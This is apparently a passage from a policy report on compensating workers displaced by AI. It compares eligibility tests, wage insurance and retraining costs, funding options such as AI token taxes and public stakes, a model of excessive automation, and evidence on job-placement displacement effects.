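So far, an employer's answer about whether AI caused a layoff does not affect anyone's benefits. If it did, a firm cutting jobs because of weak sales could blame AI, get its staff a year of paid retraining and offer them less severance pay. If the fund instead charged firms for layoffs they attributed to AI, hardly any would admit to one. In both cases, workers' eligibility would depend on what suited their former employer.

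Relying on these notices would also exclude people who lose their jobs in small groups. California's rule for mass layoffs applies to 50 or more people within 30 days, at sites with at least 75 staff. New York's applies to 25 or more full-time employees if they make up at least a third of the site's staff, or to 250 or more (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). A Californian company that cut 40 jobs every two months would never have to file a notice, even if it was openly automating.

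### Labour market statistics

A program can start paying extra benefits when national unemployment or a similar measure reaches a set level. This trigger is hard to manipulate because no single employer can move a national statistic. It also lets the program pay many people soon after the figures come out, without investigating each layoff. But anyone who loses a job before the measure reaches that level gets nothing extra. Once the extra benefits start, they also go to people whose job loss had nothing to do with AI, such as builders in a housing slump.

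A trigger for each occupation would be more precise. For example, the government could extend benefits for bookkeepers once their unemployment claims had been well above normal for three months. California already has a dashboard that uses unemployment insurance (UI) data to show AI's effects on employment by sector, according to *Will California's WARN Act Catch Up with AI* (California Employers Association, 2026). But UI data omit most freelancers, new graduates and workers who never claim. A trigger also determines only when help starts, so the scheme would still need a rule for who receives it.

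### No test of cause

A scheme could also cover every job loss, as UI does. Officials would check only a person's work record and how the job ended, so it could pay about as fast as UI. Employers would gain nothing by blaming AI. They could still disguise a resignation as a layoff to help a departing worker. They could also dispute a genuine claim, because most employers' UI tax rates rise when their former workers claim. Nearly all recipients would have lost a job, though most would not have lost it to AI, so whether the scheme pays the wrong people depends on whether it is meant for anyone who loses a job or only for those displaced by AI.

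Many people would still lack cover if the test of cause were dropped. Employers' payroll taxes fund unemployment insurance, so it usually excludes the self-employed, including independent contractors. About 16.5 million people were self-employed in 2025. Some part-time workers have earned too little to qualify, and people looking for their first job have no earnings record. Equitable Growth reports that about 1.2 million high school graduates entered the labour market in 2024, while another 1.2 million people completed a bachelor's degree.

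Congress temporarily filled some of these gaps during the pandemic. One programme covered self-employed and gig workers, another added weeks of benefits and a third raised the weekly payment. The share of unemployed people who received benefits rose to as much as 88%, but it was 90% in California and only 25% in Florida. The Department of Labor issued its first instructions to the states within days and revised them several times as inconsistencies emerged, according to NELP's *AI is New The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026). Congress can widen cover quickly in an emergency, but states would probably administer the wider cover better under permanent rules.

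Wyden's bill would set some of those rules in advance. The draft text, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), has sections on part-time work, who counts as an employee, and the jobseeker's allowance.

### Five hard cases

The table applies each test to five people or groups whom a scheme for AI would soon meet.

| | Proof of cause | Occupation list | Employer's declaration | Statistical trigger | No test of cause |
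|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a firm that blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway | No, if the investigator finds out | If their occupation is listed | Yes | If it has taken effect | Yes |
| Staff of a call centre that loses its contract to an AI supplier | If the rules cover a customer's use of AI | Probably | Depends on the wording | If it has taken effect | Yes |
| A freelancer whose orders dry up | Very hard to show | If the scheme covers the self-employed | No, as there is no employer | If the scheme covers the self-employed | If the scheme covers the self-employed |
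| A graduate who is never hired | No | No, as there is no former occupation | No, as there is no employer | If the scheme covers new entrants | If the scheme covers new entrants |
| Six people who leave a team of ten | Possible, but costly for six people | If their occupation is listed | No, if the layoff is too small for a notice | If it has taken effect | Yes, if the employer laid them off |

When a firm wrongly blames AI for layoffs, an investigator who discovers the real cause saves the fund money by denying help to the laid-off workers. Those workers need help as much as people who lost their jobs to software.

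The call centre has not automated anything itself, so under Connecticut's wording it could truthfully answer that the layoffs had nothing to do with its own use of AI. New York asks about automation in general, so there the truthful answer would be yes. TAA's third link, for suppliers and customers, would be a good model for such cases.

A freelancer has no layoff date and no employer who could confirm what happened. If an illustrator's income falls from $60,000 to $25,000 over two years, her clients may have switched to image generators or to another illustrator, or she may have chosen to work less. Tax records would eventually show the drop, but not the reason for it. The draft of California's bill that the committee examined covered contractors who had worked for a business for at least six months, but the final law covers only employees.

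Dozens of employers did not hire the graduate, and any of them might have done so without AI. California's draft would have required employers to report when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of automation. Newsom signed a version that only requires a state report on the subject by January 2028. The employers' reports would have helped researchers, but they could not have shown which graduates would otherwise have found work.

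The question doesn't arise with a jobseeker's allowance, because the graduate would only have to show that she was looking for a job. One reader of The Argument's article replied that unemployment insurance gives nothing to graduates or to people who quit, and that removing all such conditions would turn it into a universal basic income. That would be true only if the requirement to look for work were also removed, and a jobseeker's allowance keeps that requirement.

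In the team of ten, some of the six may never have been laid off. If two clerks retire and the insurer does not replace them, nobody has a claim, but the applicants who would have filled those jobs lose out.

### Whether to cover every job loss

An article in The Argument favours general cover because nobody knows how large AI's effects will be or who will suffer most. UI already exists in every state and pays out whatever the cause of the job loss, so the article concludes that the country does not need "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders". The Economic Policy Institute also wants to strengthen UI first. It warns that a separate programme for AI would need eligibility rules, enough money and repeated renewal by Congress, which let TAA lapse.

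The main argument for limiting a fund to workers displaced by AI is cost, and it holds even if officials make many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs, 200 of them to AI, which is close to the share of announced cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026. If officials judge 80% of each group correctly, they would approve 160 of those 200 people and 160 of the other 800. Half of the recipients would have lost their jobs for other reasons, and 40 people who lost theirs to AI would get nothing. But the fund would pay 320 people instead of 1,000, so it could give each of them about three times as much with the same money.

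Supporters of targeting can also appeal to fairness. When AI makes a service cheaper, all its customers gain, while a few workers lose their jobs. The Argument itself cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on the automation of telephone exchanges, which hurt the operators who held those jobs but not the next generation, who went into other work. That finding supports compensating the people who hold the jobs when they are automated. But the same argument applies to workers who lose their jobs because a rival firm invents a better product. The fairness case for TAA was stronger because the government itself had chosen to lower tariffs.

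A fund with a clear purpose might also be easier to get through Congress, as TAA was when it accompanied trade deals. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring a programme of automation adjustment assistance that could expand as the effects on jobs grow. A narrow programme is harder to sustain than to pass, because it has few beneficiaries to defend it. TAA had only 21,286 participants in 2021.

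The strongest reason to avoid a test of cause is that workers' needs depend little on why they lost their jobs. The customer service agent needs about the same help whether her employer bought software, moved the calls abroad or went bankrupt. Her needs depend much more on whether other call centres are hiring. A scheme could therefore give basic support after every job loss and keep its most expensive help, such as a year of paid retraining, for people whose occupation has few vacancies or who are still out of work after three months. Officials can check both conditions far more easily than why an employer cut a job.

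A three-month wait has drawbacks. TAA trainees who started their courses sooner did better, and some people might put off taking a job to qualify. Using vacancies alone would avoid the delay but bring back some of the problems of an occupation list. Officials could, however, update the vacancy data every month from actual job advertisements.

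## What the schemes would cost and who would pay

The cost of a scheme depends mostly on how many people can claim and how much pay they have lost. For wage insurance, a simple formula gives the rough yearly cost as a share of all the wages the scheme covers:

p × s × g × T

Here p is the share of workers who lose a job and find another each year, s is the subsidy rate, g is the average fall in their wages, and T is the number of years payments last.

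Suppose a scheme covers 1,000 workers who earn $50,000 each, a total payroll of $50 million. Each year, 20 of them (2%) lose their jobs and find new ones that pay 20% less on average, and the scheme covers half the gap for two years. Each of the 20 gets an average of $5,000 a year. From the second year on, two groups of 20 receive payments at the same time, so the scheme pays out $200,000 a year, or 0.4% of payroll. If 10% of workers lost their jobs and found new ones each year, and their pay fell by 40% on average, the scheme would pay 200 people an average of $10,000 a year each, or 4% of payroll in total.

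Both cases are illustrations, not forecasts. The table adds training costs on the assumption that half of these workers retrain at TAA's average cost of about $13,000 for the course and $23,000 for income support. The table's dollar figures are yearly costs per covered worker, at an average salary of $50,000.

| | Milder case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lose a job and find another each year | 2% | 10% |
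| Average fall in pay | 20% | 40% |
| Wage insurance | 0.4% of payroll ($200) | 4% ($2,000) |
| Courses | 0.26% ($130) | 1.3% ($650) |
| Income support during courses | 0.46% ($230) | 2.3% ($1,150) |
| Total | 1.12% ($560) | 7.6% ($3,800) |

For a US labour force of 170 million, the total would be about $95 billion a year, rising to $650 billion in the severe case. Training would then cost five times as much because five times as many people would need it. Wage insurance would cost ten times as much because each claim would also be twice as large.

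These figures are gross costs and assume that everyone eligible claims. Hyman and colleagues found that RTAA saved the government more than it cost, and most eligible workers never claimed it. Wage insurance would also cost less if fewer people found new jobs, but unemployment benefits would then cost more.

Litan's published estimate is far lower. The 2005 Brookings plan, which he co-wrote, had the same subsidy rate and duration as in the table, and its estimated cost was $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker (a little over $40 in today's prices).

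The formula gives almost the same answer if only people with long service can claim. Between 2023 and 2025, about 1.1 million workers a year lost jobs they had held for at least three years, and two thirds of them were working again by January 2026. That makes p about 0.4%, and with a 20% fall in pay the cost is about $43 per worker. The match is partly luck, since the 2005 plan also capped payments at $10,000 a year, but it suggests Litan's figure was reasonable for an ordinary labour market. In a large wave of AI layoffs, the cost could be more than forty times higher.

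### Why private insurers do not sell this cover

Wage insurance may cost only $43 a year, but no company offers it. One reason is that workers often know more than an insurer about how safe their jobs are. Suppose 90 of every 100 workers have a 1% chance of a claim each year, the other ten have an 11% chance, and a claim costs $10,000. The average risk is 2%, so an insurer that sold to everyone would need to charge $200 each. But the safer workers can expect to get back only $100, so many of them won't buy. If none of them do, the insurer has to charge the other ten $1,100 each.

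Economists call this adverse selection. Manhattan Institute's *Wage Stagnation and Its Discontents* suggests that platforms for gig workers could offer wage insurance if cover were compulsory for everyone at a firm, so that individuals could not wait to opt in until they expected to need it. But a company that planned to automate its call centre next year would still have a good reason to buy cover this year, so the insurance would probably have to be compulsory for employers too.

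The other reason is that AI could cause many claims at once. An insurer with 100,000 customers and a 2% risk expects 2,000 claims a year. If people lost their jobs independently of one another, the number would rarely differ by more than about 100. A premium of $200 would bring in $20 million, enough to pay 2,000 claims averaging $10,000. If AI caused 10% of the customers to move into lower-paid jobs in one year, the insurer would owe $100 million. It could hold enough capital for such a year, but it would have to charge higher premiums in all the other years to cover the cost of that capital. Other insurers could not easily take on the risk, because their own customers would be claiming at the same time.

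A government can solve the first problem by making everyone join, and can ease the second by borrowing in a bad year and repaying over decades.

### Assets that pay if machines take most jobs

The economist Robin Hanson thinks financial markets could insure workers against automation without ordinary insurers. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he proposes splitting each unit of a mix of global shares, bonds and property funds into two claims. Workers would buy the claim that turns into the whole unit if machines suddenly take most jobs before a set date. Investors would buy the other claim, which turns into the whole unit if that doesn't happen.

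Suppose a fund unit is worth $100 and traders see a 5% chance that machines will take most jobs by the claim's date. The workers' claim would cost roughly $5 and the investors' claim $95. If the jobs disappeared, a worker's $5 claim would become a fund unit, worth $100 if the assets had kept their value. Otherwise, the investor would earn an extra $5, and workers would buy new claims with a later date. The price of the workers' claim would also be a running public estimate of the risk.

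This plan deals well with both of the insurers' problems. Nobody can gain by hiding their personal risk, because the payment depends on a national statistic. The assets already exist when claims fall due, so no insurer can run out of money.

But it would do little for the customer service agent. Hanson's example of a trigger is a fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. The US rate, now about 62%, could fall to 40%, with tens of millions of people out of work, and the claims would still not pay out. Hanson points out that people who lost their jobs early could sell their claims, whose price would rise if the event looked likely, but that helps only if investors expect participation to fall much further. A claim that paid if customer service jobs halved within five years would suit the agent better.

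The insurance may also cost more than it seems. Hanson calculates that a worker who earns $30,000 a year and has a 1% yearly risk of losing the job to machines could buy insurance for about $300 a year, which would pay out $30,000, or one year's wages. Someone with twenty working years left would need many times that amount, unless the assets soared in value, as they might in an economy where machines did most of the work.

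The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson replies that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. But people with little money to spare are unlikely to buy protection against something so remote. Hanson suggests that technology firms could buy claims for their staff, and cities could buy them for their residents. He also notes that current regulations may prevent the sale of these claims to workers.

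### Where the money could come from

Several sources could fund a public scheme. The table gives the likely effects of each, based on ordinary economic reasoning rather than tests of these particular charges.

| Source of money | Who probably bears the cost | Whether the money arrives when claims do |
|---|---|---|
| Employer and worker contributions | Mostly workers | Steadily, but less comes in as payrolls shrink |
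| Charges on firms that lay people off | Those firms' owners and customers, and some job seekers | After the layoffs, if the firm survives |
| Levies on AI use | AI companies, businesses that use AI and their customers | Grows with spending on AI |
| Public stakes in AI companies | Existing shareholders | When companies pay dividends or the government sells shares |
| General taxation | Taxpayers, now or later | Yes, if the government borrows |

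Workers tend to bear most of a payroll contribution over time, including the employer's share, because employers offset it with smaller pay rises. When many people lose their jobs, contributions fall just as claims rise, and Mills (2025) points out in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* that income tax receipts would fall too.

A fund could save for this in advance. If it collected 1% of payroll each year for ten years and spent 0.4%, it would have reserves equal to 6% of a year's payroll. If the cost of wage insurance then rose to 4% of payroll, those reserves would cover the shortfall for about two years. If the layoffs came in the second year, the fund would not have saved enough to cover them.

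A charge on layoffs puts more of the cost on the employers who cause it. UI taxes already do this in part, but caps on employers' rates mean that firms that lay off many people may not pay the full cost, according to AI Frontiers. The Hamilton Project's *Fundamental Restructuring of Unemployment Insurance* proposes a redesign of UI that would reduce firms' incentive to lay people off and add wage insurance without raising more revenue. It estimates that the share of laid-off workers whose pay drops very sharply in their next job could fall from 14% to 7%.

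Charges on layoffs make it harder for job seekers to find work, because an employer who must pay to dismiss people will be more careful about hiring them. A firm can avoid the charge by using contractors or by not replacing people who leave, and a firm that goes bankrupt can't pay it.

Levies on AI use would raise more money as firms bought more AI. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill to tax tokens, the small units of data that AI models process. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever was greater. Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less and increase as it rose above that. The money would fund jobs in fields such as construction, child care and elder care, not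 wage insurance.

Casar argues that such a tax would raise money even if employers fired workers before AI companies made a profit, which a tax on profits would not. He also wants to correct a bias in the tax system, since a company that replaces a worker with software stops paying payroll tax on that worker's wages. AI companies would pay the tax but could pass some of it on by raising their prices. How much they passed on would depend on how hard they competed with each other.

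The starting tax rates are low for the size of the problem. A 3% tax would raise the $34 billion that wage insurance alone would cost in the milder case only if AI companies had about $1.1 trillion in taxable sales a year. In the severe case, they would need more than $11 trillion, roughly a third of US economic output. Higher rates in a slump would help, but AI prices could fall so fast that spending on AI grew much less than its use. The tax would also apply to every use of AI, including the many that put nobody out of work.

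Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans a stake in them through shares. About seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*.

A government fund that holds shares in AI companies is attractive because the shares should be worth most if those companies make large profits by replacing workers. But Schena, who studies such funds at Tufts University, points out that these companies need a lot of cash and have uncertain prospects. They may pay no dividends for years, and if the government had to sell its shares in a crash, it would get little for them. He also notes that no current rule would direct the income from government shareholdings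 to people who lose their jobs.

Alaska's Permanent Fund, which has invested the state's surplus oil revenue since 1976, pays a yearly dividend to all residents. The dividend will be $1,200 in 2026, after a peak of more than $3,200 in 2022. Equal payments to everyone are popular, but each person gets little. If a national fund held $1 trillion in AI shares and earned 3% a year in cash, it could pay out $30 billion a year. That would be about $88 for every American, or nearly $9,000 for each of the 3.4 million workers displaced in the milder case.

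Mills would tax company shares only after an index of job disruption passed a set level. That avoids taking half of any company in advance, but by then share prices may have fallen or owners may have moved their holdings abroad.

General taxation is the most dependable source in a crisis because the federal government can borrow whatever the scheme owes. Who bears the cost then depends on which taxes Congress later raises. But Congress may stop paying, as it did with TAA. It would be sensible to write the benefits into permanent law, borrow in bad years and repay some of the debt with a levy on AI. The levy would then not have to cover claims in the year they are made.

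### The layoff trap

Who pays could also affect how many people lose their jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which firms automate so much that they reduce their own profits. This happens because laid-off workers spend less, and each firm ignores most of the sales that other firms lose through its layoffs.

Suppose seven identical firms sell to the same customers. A worker costs $50,000 a year and AI does the same work for $15,000, so replacing her saves $35,000. She recovers 30% of her old pay through a new job or benefits, which leaves her $35,000 poorer. Workers spend half their income on the seven firms' products, so together the firms lose $17,500 in sales. But only a seventh of that, $2,500, falls on the firm that laid her off. The other six lose $15,000 between them. (The proportions are those of one of the paper's own examples.)

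Installing the AI also costs money, and more for each further job because firms automate the easiest ones first. Call the rate at which this cost rises k. The share of jobs that each firm automates, and the share that would give all the firms together the highest profit, are:

each firm's choice = (saving − lost sales ÷ number of firms) ÷ k

best joint choice = (saving − lost sales) ÷ k

With k at $50,000, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, although all seven would make more profit if they all stopped at 35%. No firm gains by holding back alone, because it would still lose sales as its rivals automated. Anthropic gives a similar reason for wanting any limits on displacement to cover every firm. The gap between the two shares grows with the number of firms and is zero for a monopolist.

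Better re-employment narrows the gap between how much firms automate and the best joint choice. If retraining and wage insurance let laid-off workers recover 80% of their old pay instead of 30%, the lost sales per job fall from $17,500 to $5,000. Each firm then automates slightly more, about 69% of jobs, but the best joint choice rises to 60%. The number of layoffs stays much the same, but each one does less harm. If workers recovered all of their pay, the gap would vanish, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

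Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated job would fully correct the firms' choice. A tax on profits would not, because the most profitable choice before the tax would still be the most profitable after it. In the example, the right tax is $15,000 a year per automated job, which equals the sales the other six firms lose from each layoff. Spending the revenue on retraining or wage insurance would help workers recover more of their pay. If they recovered 80%, the right tax would be only about $4,300. A 3% levy on the AI's $15,000 price would come to $450, which would raise some money but hardly change what firms do.

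The model leaves out who finances the benefits. If employed workers fund wage insurance through contributions, they have less to spend, and much of the drop in spending moves from one household to another. Spending recovers more fully if the money comes from owners who would otherwise have saved it.

The basic model also has one industry, one period, identical firms and fixed wages, and its owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and still find the gap. By their formula, the gap would shrink only from 30 percentage points to about 26 if owners spent half their profits on the seven firms' products.

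A more serious objection is that, in the basic model, customers' gains from lower prices offset part of the firms' losses. Firms always produce the same amount, and when people spend less, prices fall until everything sells, so customers get the same goods for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a related problem with more productive AI, where their measure understates what people can buy because it is in money terms. This weakens their claim that excessive automation leaves everyone worse off, though the laid-off workers still lose.

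The money that owners save could also pay for investment in other industries, and a central bank could cut interest rates to support spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. It would take data to tell which effect is larger. The clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits across an industry that is laying people off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that AI has not yet displaced enough workers to produce that sign.

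## What happens if there are few jobs to move to

Wage insurance pays only people who have found a new job, and retraining helps only if employers are hiring when the course ends. If vacancies are scarce, helping some people find work may just leave others without it.

Suppose a town has 100 equally qualified job seekers and 60 vacancies, so each person has a 60% chance of finding work. A programme coaches 20 of them, and 16 get jobs instead of the 12 who would have found work without coaching. That leaves 44 vacancies for the other 80 people, whose chances fall to 55%. A researcher who compares the two groups will find a gap of 25 percentage points and call the programme a success, but 40 people in the town are still out of work. If the programme coached all 100, everyone's chances would be 60% again.

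The number of vacancies can change, because employers may create jobs when good applicants are easy to find. In the standard economic model, they create enough jobs to leave other applicants no worse off. But a firm with a fixed number of machines or managers gains less from each extra worker than from the one before, so it may not create that many.

### The French experiment

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) measured how much a programme's participants gain at the expense of other job seekers. From 2007 the French government paid private agencies to coach graduates under 30 who had been looking for work for at least six months. Each graduate was supposed to meet their caseworker every week. An agency earned most of its fee only if the graduate found a job lasting at least six months and kept it.

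The economists used two lotteries. The first set the share of eligible graduates the programme would cover in each of 235 local areas, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The second chose which graduates in each area got the offer. The areas with no programme show what would have happened without it. An ordinary trial can't show this if its comparison group competes with participants for the same jobs.

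Eight months later, among graduates who were out of work at the start, those with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those without one in the same areas. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than graduates in areas with no programme. The offer therefore raised the chance of a long-term job by only about 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

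The economists estimate that 36 of every 1,000 graduates who enrolled found a long-term job because of the programme. For every 1,000 who enrolled, about 2,300 eligible graduates in the same areas did not take part in the programme, and an estimated 48 of them missed out on a job because of it. That is a net loss of 12 jobs, though the economists warn against taking the figure literally because the margin of error is wide. They found no evidence of a net gain. An ordinary trial comparing the two groups would have found a gain of 57 jobs. After a year, even the difference between graduates who were offered the programme and those who were not had disappeared.

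The evidence that other graduates lost out is not conclusive. The 2.1-point loss is only marginally significant, and it occurred mainly among men, which nobody has explained. The losses also didn't clearly grow with the share of graduates who got an offer, as would be expected. This may be because eligible graduates were only about a fifth of young job seekers, so even large differences in coverage hardly changed the competition for jobs. Results also differ across the earlier studies that Crépon and colleagues review. A British programme for young people had no significant effect on non-participants, while a Danish trial of job-search help found signs of substantial harm to them.

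The result for weak job markets matters most for AI layoffs. Among graduates who entered the experiment as the 2008 recession approached, those without an offer in areas with high unemployment were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a long-term job. There was no significant loss in other areas. If AI puts many people out of work at once, most places could have similarly weak job markets.

### Expanding a small programme

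Most of the favourable results for retraining and wage insurance come from programmes too small to affect the job market, so they could overstate what a scheme for millions would do. J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, points to a further problem with low take-up. Only 35% of the graduates offered a place enrolled, and the rest had to compete for jobs with those who got coaching.

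Training can avoid some of this harm if it relieves a shortage. Suppose ten of the town's 60 vacancies are for nurses and none of the 100 job seekers is a nurse. Only 50 job seekers will find work, but if ten of the 100 train as nurses, 60 will. Neither coaching nor a course in a field that already has plenty of applicants can raise the number who find work in this way.

Scarce jobs also strengthen the case for generous unemployment insurance (UI). If higher benefits lead the agent to search less hard, someone else is likely to take the job she would have had, so total employment falls by less. Crépon and colleagues report that when other economists used the French results to calculate the best level of benefits, allowing for this effect raised it by 10 percentage points of the former wage, and by another five in bad times.

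A government could test whether a new scheme creates jobs or only redistributes them by copying the French design and introducing the scheme at different scales in different places. If it relied on an ordinary trial, it might approve a scheme that does not raise overall employment.

### Three situations

The customer service agent's prospects depend on the rest of the job market. Her occupation might disappear while hospitals, hotels and builders are still hiring. Many occupations might shrink together for a few years before employers start hiring again. Or employers might permanently need fewer people. The table shows how each kind of help would work in these three cases.

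| | One occupation disappears while others grow | Many occupations shrink for a few years | Demand for human work falls for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Pays for a job search | Supports people until hiring recovers, if it lasts long enough | Runs out before most people find work |
| Wage insurance | Works as intended | Helps those who find work, perhaps at others' expense | Gives nothing to people without jobs and ends while pay is still low |
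| Retraining | Works if the course leads to a growing occupation | Uses the time well, but only if jobs return by the end of the course | Fills the remaining shortages, but mostly changes who gets the jobs |
| Public jobs | Seldom needed | Add work when it is scarce | Add work for as long as the government pays |
| Payments to everyone | Cost a lot for a small problem | Arrive quickly if the system already exists | Provide a lasting income |

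Many people could still work even if demand for workers fell permanently. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a scenario of "major permanent job displacement" in which the number of workers is 6% lower after three decades, equivalent to about 10 million people in today's labour force. Employers would still replace staff who retired or left, so a retraining course or wage top-up could help the agent herself. But if the number of jobs didn't grow, someone else would probably be out of work in her place.

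At first, a temporary slump and a permanent decline in jobs could look much the same. Unemployment might be 10% in either case, and officials would have to choose between temporary and lasting help before they knew which it was. Output can help distinguish the two. In an ordinary recession, firms cut jobs because they are selling less, whereas Anthropic describes its worst case as record unemployment in an economy with record output. But employment can also lag behind output in an ordinary recovery, so it might take years to be sure.

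### From insurance to a lasting income

Insurance replaces part of what a person has lost until she recovers. If she is unlikely to recover, the time limit makes little sense, and basing the payment on her old salary is harder to justify. Suppose UI paid the agent $480 a week and a programmer who used to earn $150,000 a year three times as much. That might be reasonable for six months. After five years, with neither likely to work again, other taxpayers might ask why the programmer still gets more.

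Anthropic addresses this in Tier 3 of its framework, which covers unemployment above any previous peak. Unemployment insurance would last longer as conditions worsened, but payments would gradually move towards the same amount for everyone. Wage insurance would have higher limits and last longer, and help with basic needs would reach more people, including those with too little work. Anthropic also lists a universal basic income, shares for workers and a public fund that invests in AI, but is not ready to recommend any of them. It warns that some measures for a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one, because they tie income more closely to having a job.

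Marinescu would start both her temporary AI Adjustment Insurance and the Digital Dividend, a small payment to everyone, before anyone knows which will be needed. A tax on the digital sector would fund the dividend, and the government could raise the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy. A payment of $1,000 a year would cost about $340 billion and replace only 2% of the agent's old salary. At that level, its main value would be to set up a way to pay everyone before larger payments were needed.

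Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, proposed an AI Dividend in April 2026 while running for Congress. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), it would pay Americans directly once AI "meaningfully displaces" workers. Some of the money would go to training and to government oversight of AI. A tax on AI use and public stakes in AI companies would help pay for the plan. Bores compares it to fire insurance, but the payments would depend on displacement across the national economy rather than on what each person lost. Holding off payments until that displacement happens saves money in the meantime, but the government would have to measure it and start the payments quickly.

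A payment large enough to live on would be expensive. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for every American, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest. Replacing existing benefits with the payment would reduce the extra cost, but many disabled, elderly and poor people would be worse off.

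Cash payments would also leave some losses uncovered. People who are out of work for years earn smaller Social Security pensions, and many Americans lose their health insurance along with their jobs. A lasting income scheme would need to deal with both.

### Creating public jobs

The government could instead add vacancies. If it created 40 useful jobs in the town with 100 job seekers, everyone could work.

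The United States has hired unemployed people on a large scale before. Unemployment was above 14% in every year from 1931 to 1940, and Dynan and colleagues note that the Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million people, in a labour force of about 50 million. The same share today would be about 10 million. They doubt that construction could absorb so many people now, because it needs more skill and equipment than it did then. They prefer jobs caring for children and older people. Some of this work requires little training, and many families can't afford to pay for it. But good carers need patience and some liking for the work, and not all displaced workers have both.

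Two Democratic proposals from 2026 take this approach. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, the bill to tax AI tokens, would create a Work Protection Administration, according to the Office of Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The agency would give states, cities, non-profits, unions and others grants to create jobs.

Representative Ayanna Pressley's resolution goes further, calling for every adult to have an enforceable right to a public job, with federal funding and local management, according to her office's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026). The jobs would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026).

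At $25 an hour, the agent would earn $52,000 a year working full time, slightly more than before she lost her job. None of the insurance schemes could achieve that. Employing 10 million people would cost $520 billion a year in wages alone, about a tenth of the cost of the basic income. But the programme's size would be hard to limit. The hotel that offered the agent $40,000 would have to raise its pay or lose staff to the government. Pressley's office presents this pressure on low-wage employers as an advantage, but it could also close some businesses and draw millions of people who already had jobs into the programme.

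The token tax would pay for far fewer jobs. At the starting rate of 3%, the tax on every $100 billion of AI sales would cover the wages of about 58,000 people at $25 an hour.

Americans seem to prefer jobs to cash. *AI could destroy the labor market* (Bruenig, 2026) cites a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, in which 54% wanted the response to AI unemployment to be "creating good-paying jobs" and 17% favoured direct income support. The margin was narrower in a survey of 12,000 people that Dynan and colleagues cite. Asked to imagine that machines did almost all paid work, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% a universal payment. The first poll's wording probably increased support for jobs, since it described them as "good-paying".

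Another way to open up jobs is to encourage people to retire earlier or work shorter weeks. This only works if displaced workers can do the jobs that open up, and a customer service agent can't fill a retiring electrician's job. Early retirement may still help older people who have given up hope of finding work. Dynan and colleagues cite German research which found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with life once they retired.

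### Which situation is likely

Past experience suggests that workers will find other jobs. When a technology makes something cheaper, customers can spend the savings on other things, and the businesses that sell those things hire more people. After telephone operators' jobs were automated, for instance, the next generation found other work. The economist Edwards, interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, rejects the idea that displaced Americans will never be able to work again, though she thinks the country is badly unprepared for mass unemployment.

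Matt Bruenig accepts that AI could destroy the labour market but questions whether the country needs new policies in response. The welfare state's record partly supports him. During the pandemic, Congress extended unemployment benefits to millions of people within weeks, and Social Security already provides a lasting income to tens of millions of retired people. This record suggests the country could cope with job losses, but it doesn't show whether the jobs will come back. Social Security also depends on taxes on wages, which would bring in less if employers needed fewer workers.

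The argument for expecting something worse is that AI is improving quickly and can do many kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

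That breadth weakens the lesson from history. A telephone operator could become a typist because the automatic exchange could not type. The software that replaces a customer service agent may also be able to process insurance claims, keep accounts and answer a law firm's letters. If customers spend their savings on new services, AI may be able to provide some of those too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a future where the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job, as quoted in Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*.

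The index covers only remote projects that a client can describe and hand over, so it doesn't measure work such as nursing or plumbing. Firms also take time to reorganise around a new technology. If the change takes 20 years, much of the decline in jobs can happen through retirement and young people choosing other fields, but if it takes three, most of it will happen through layoffs.

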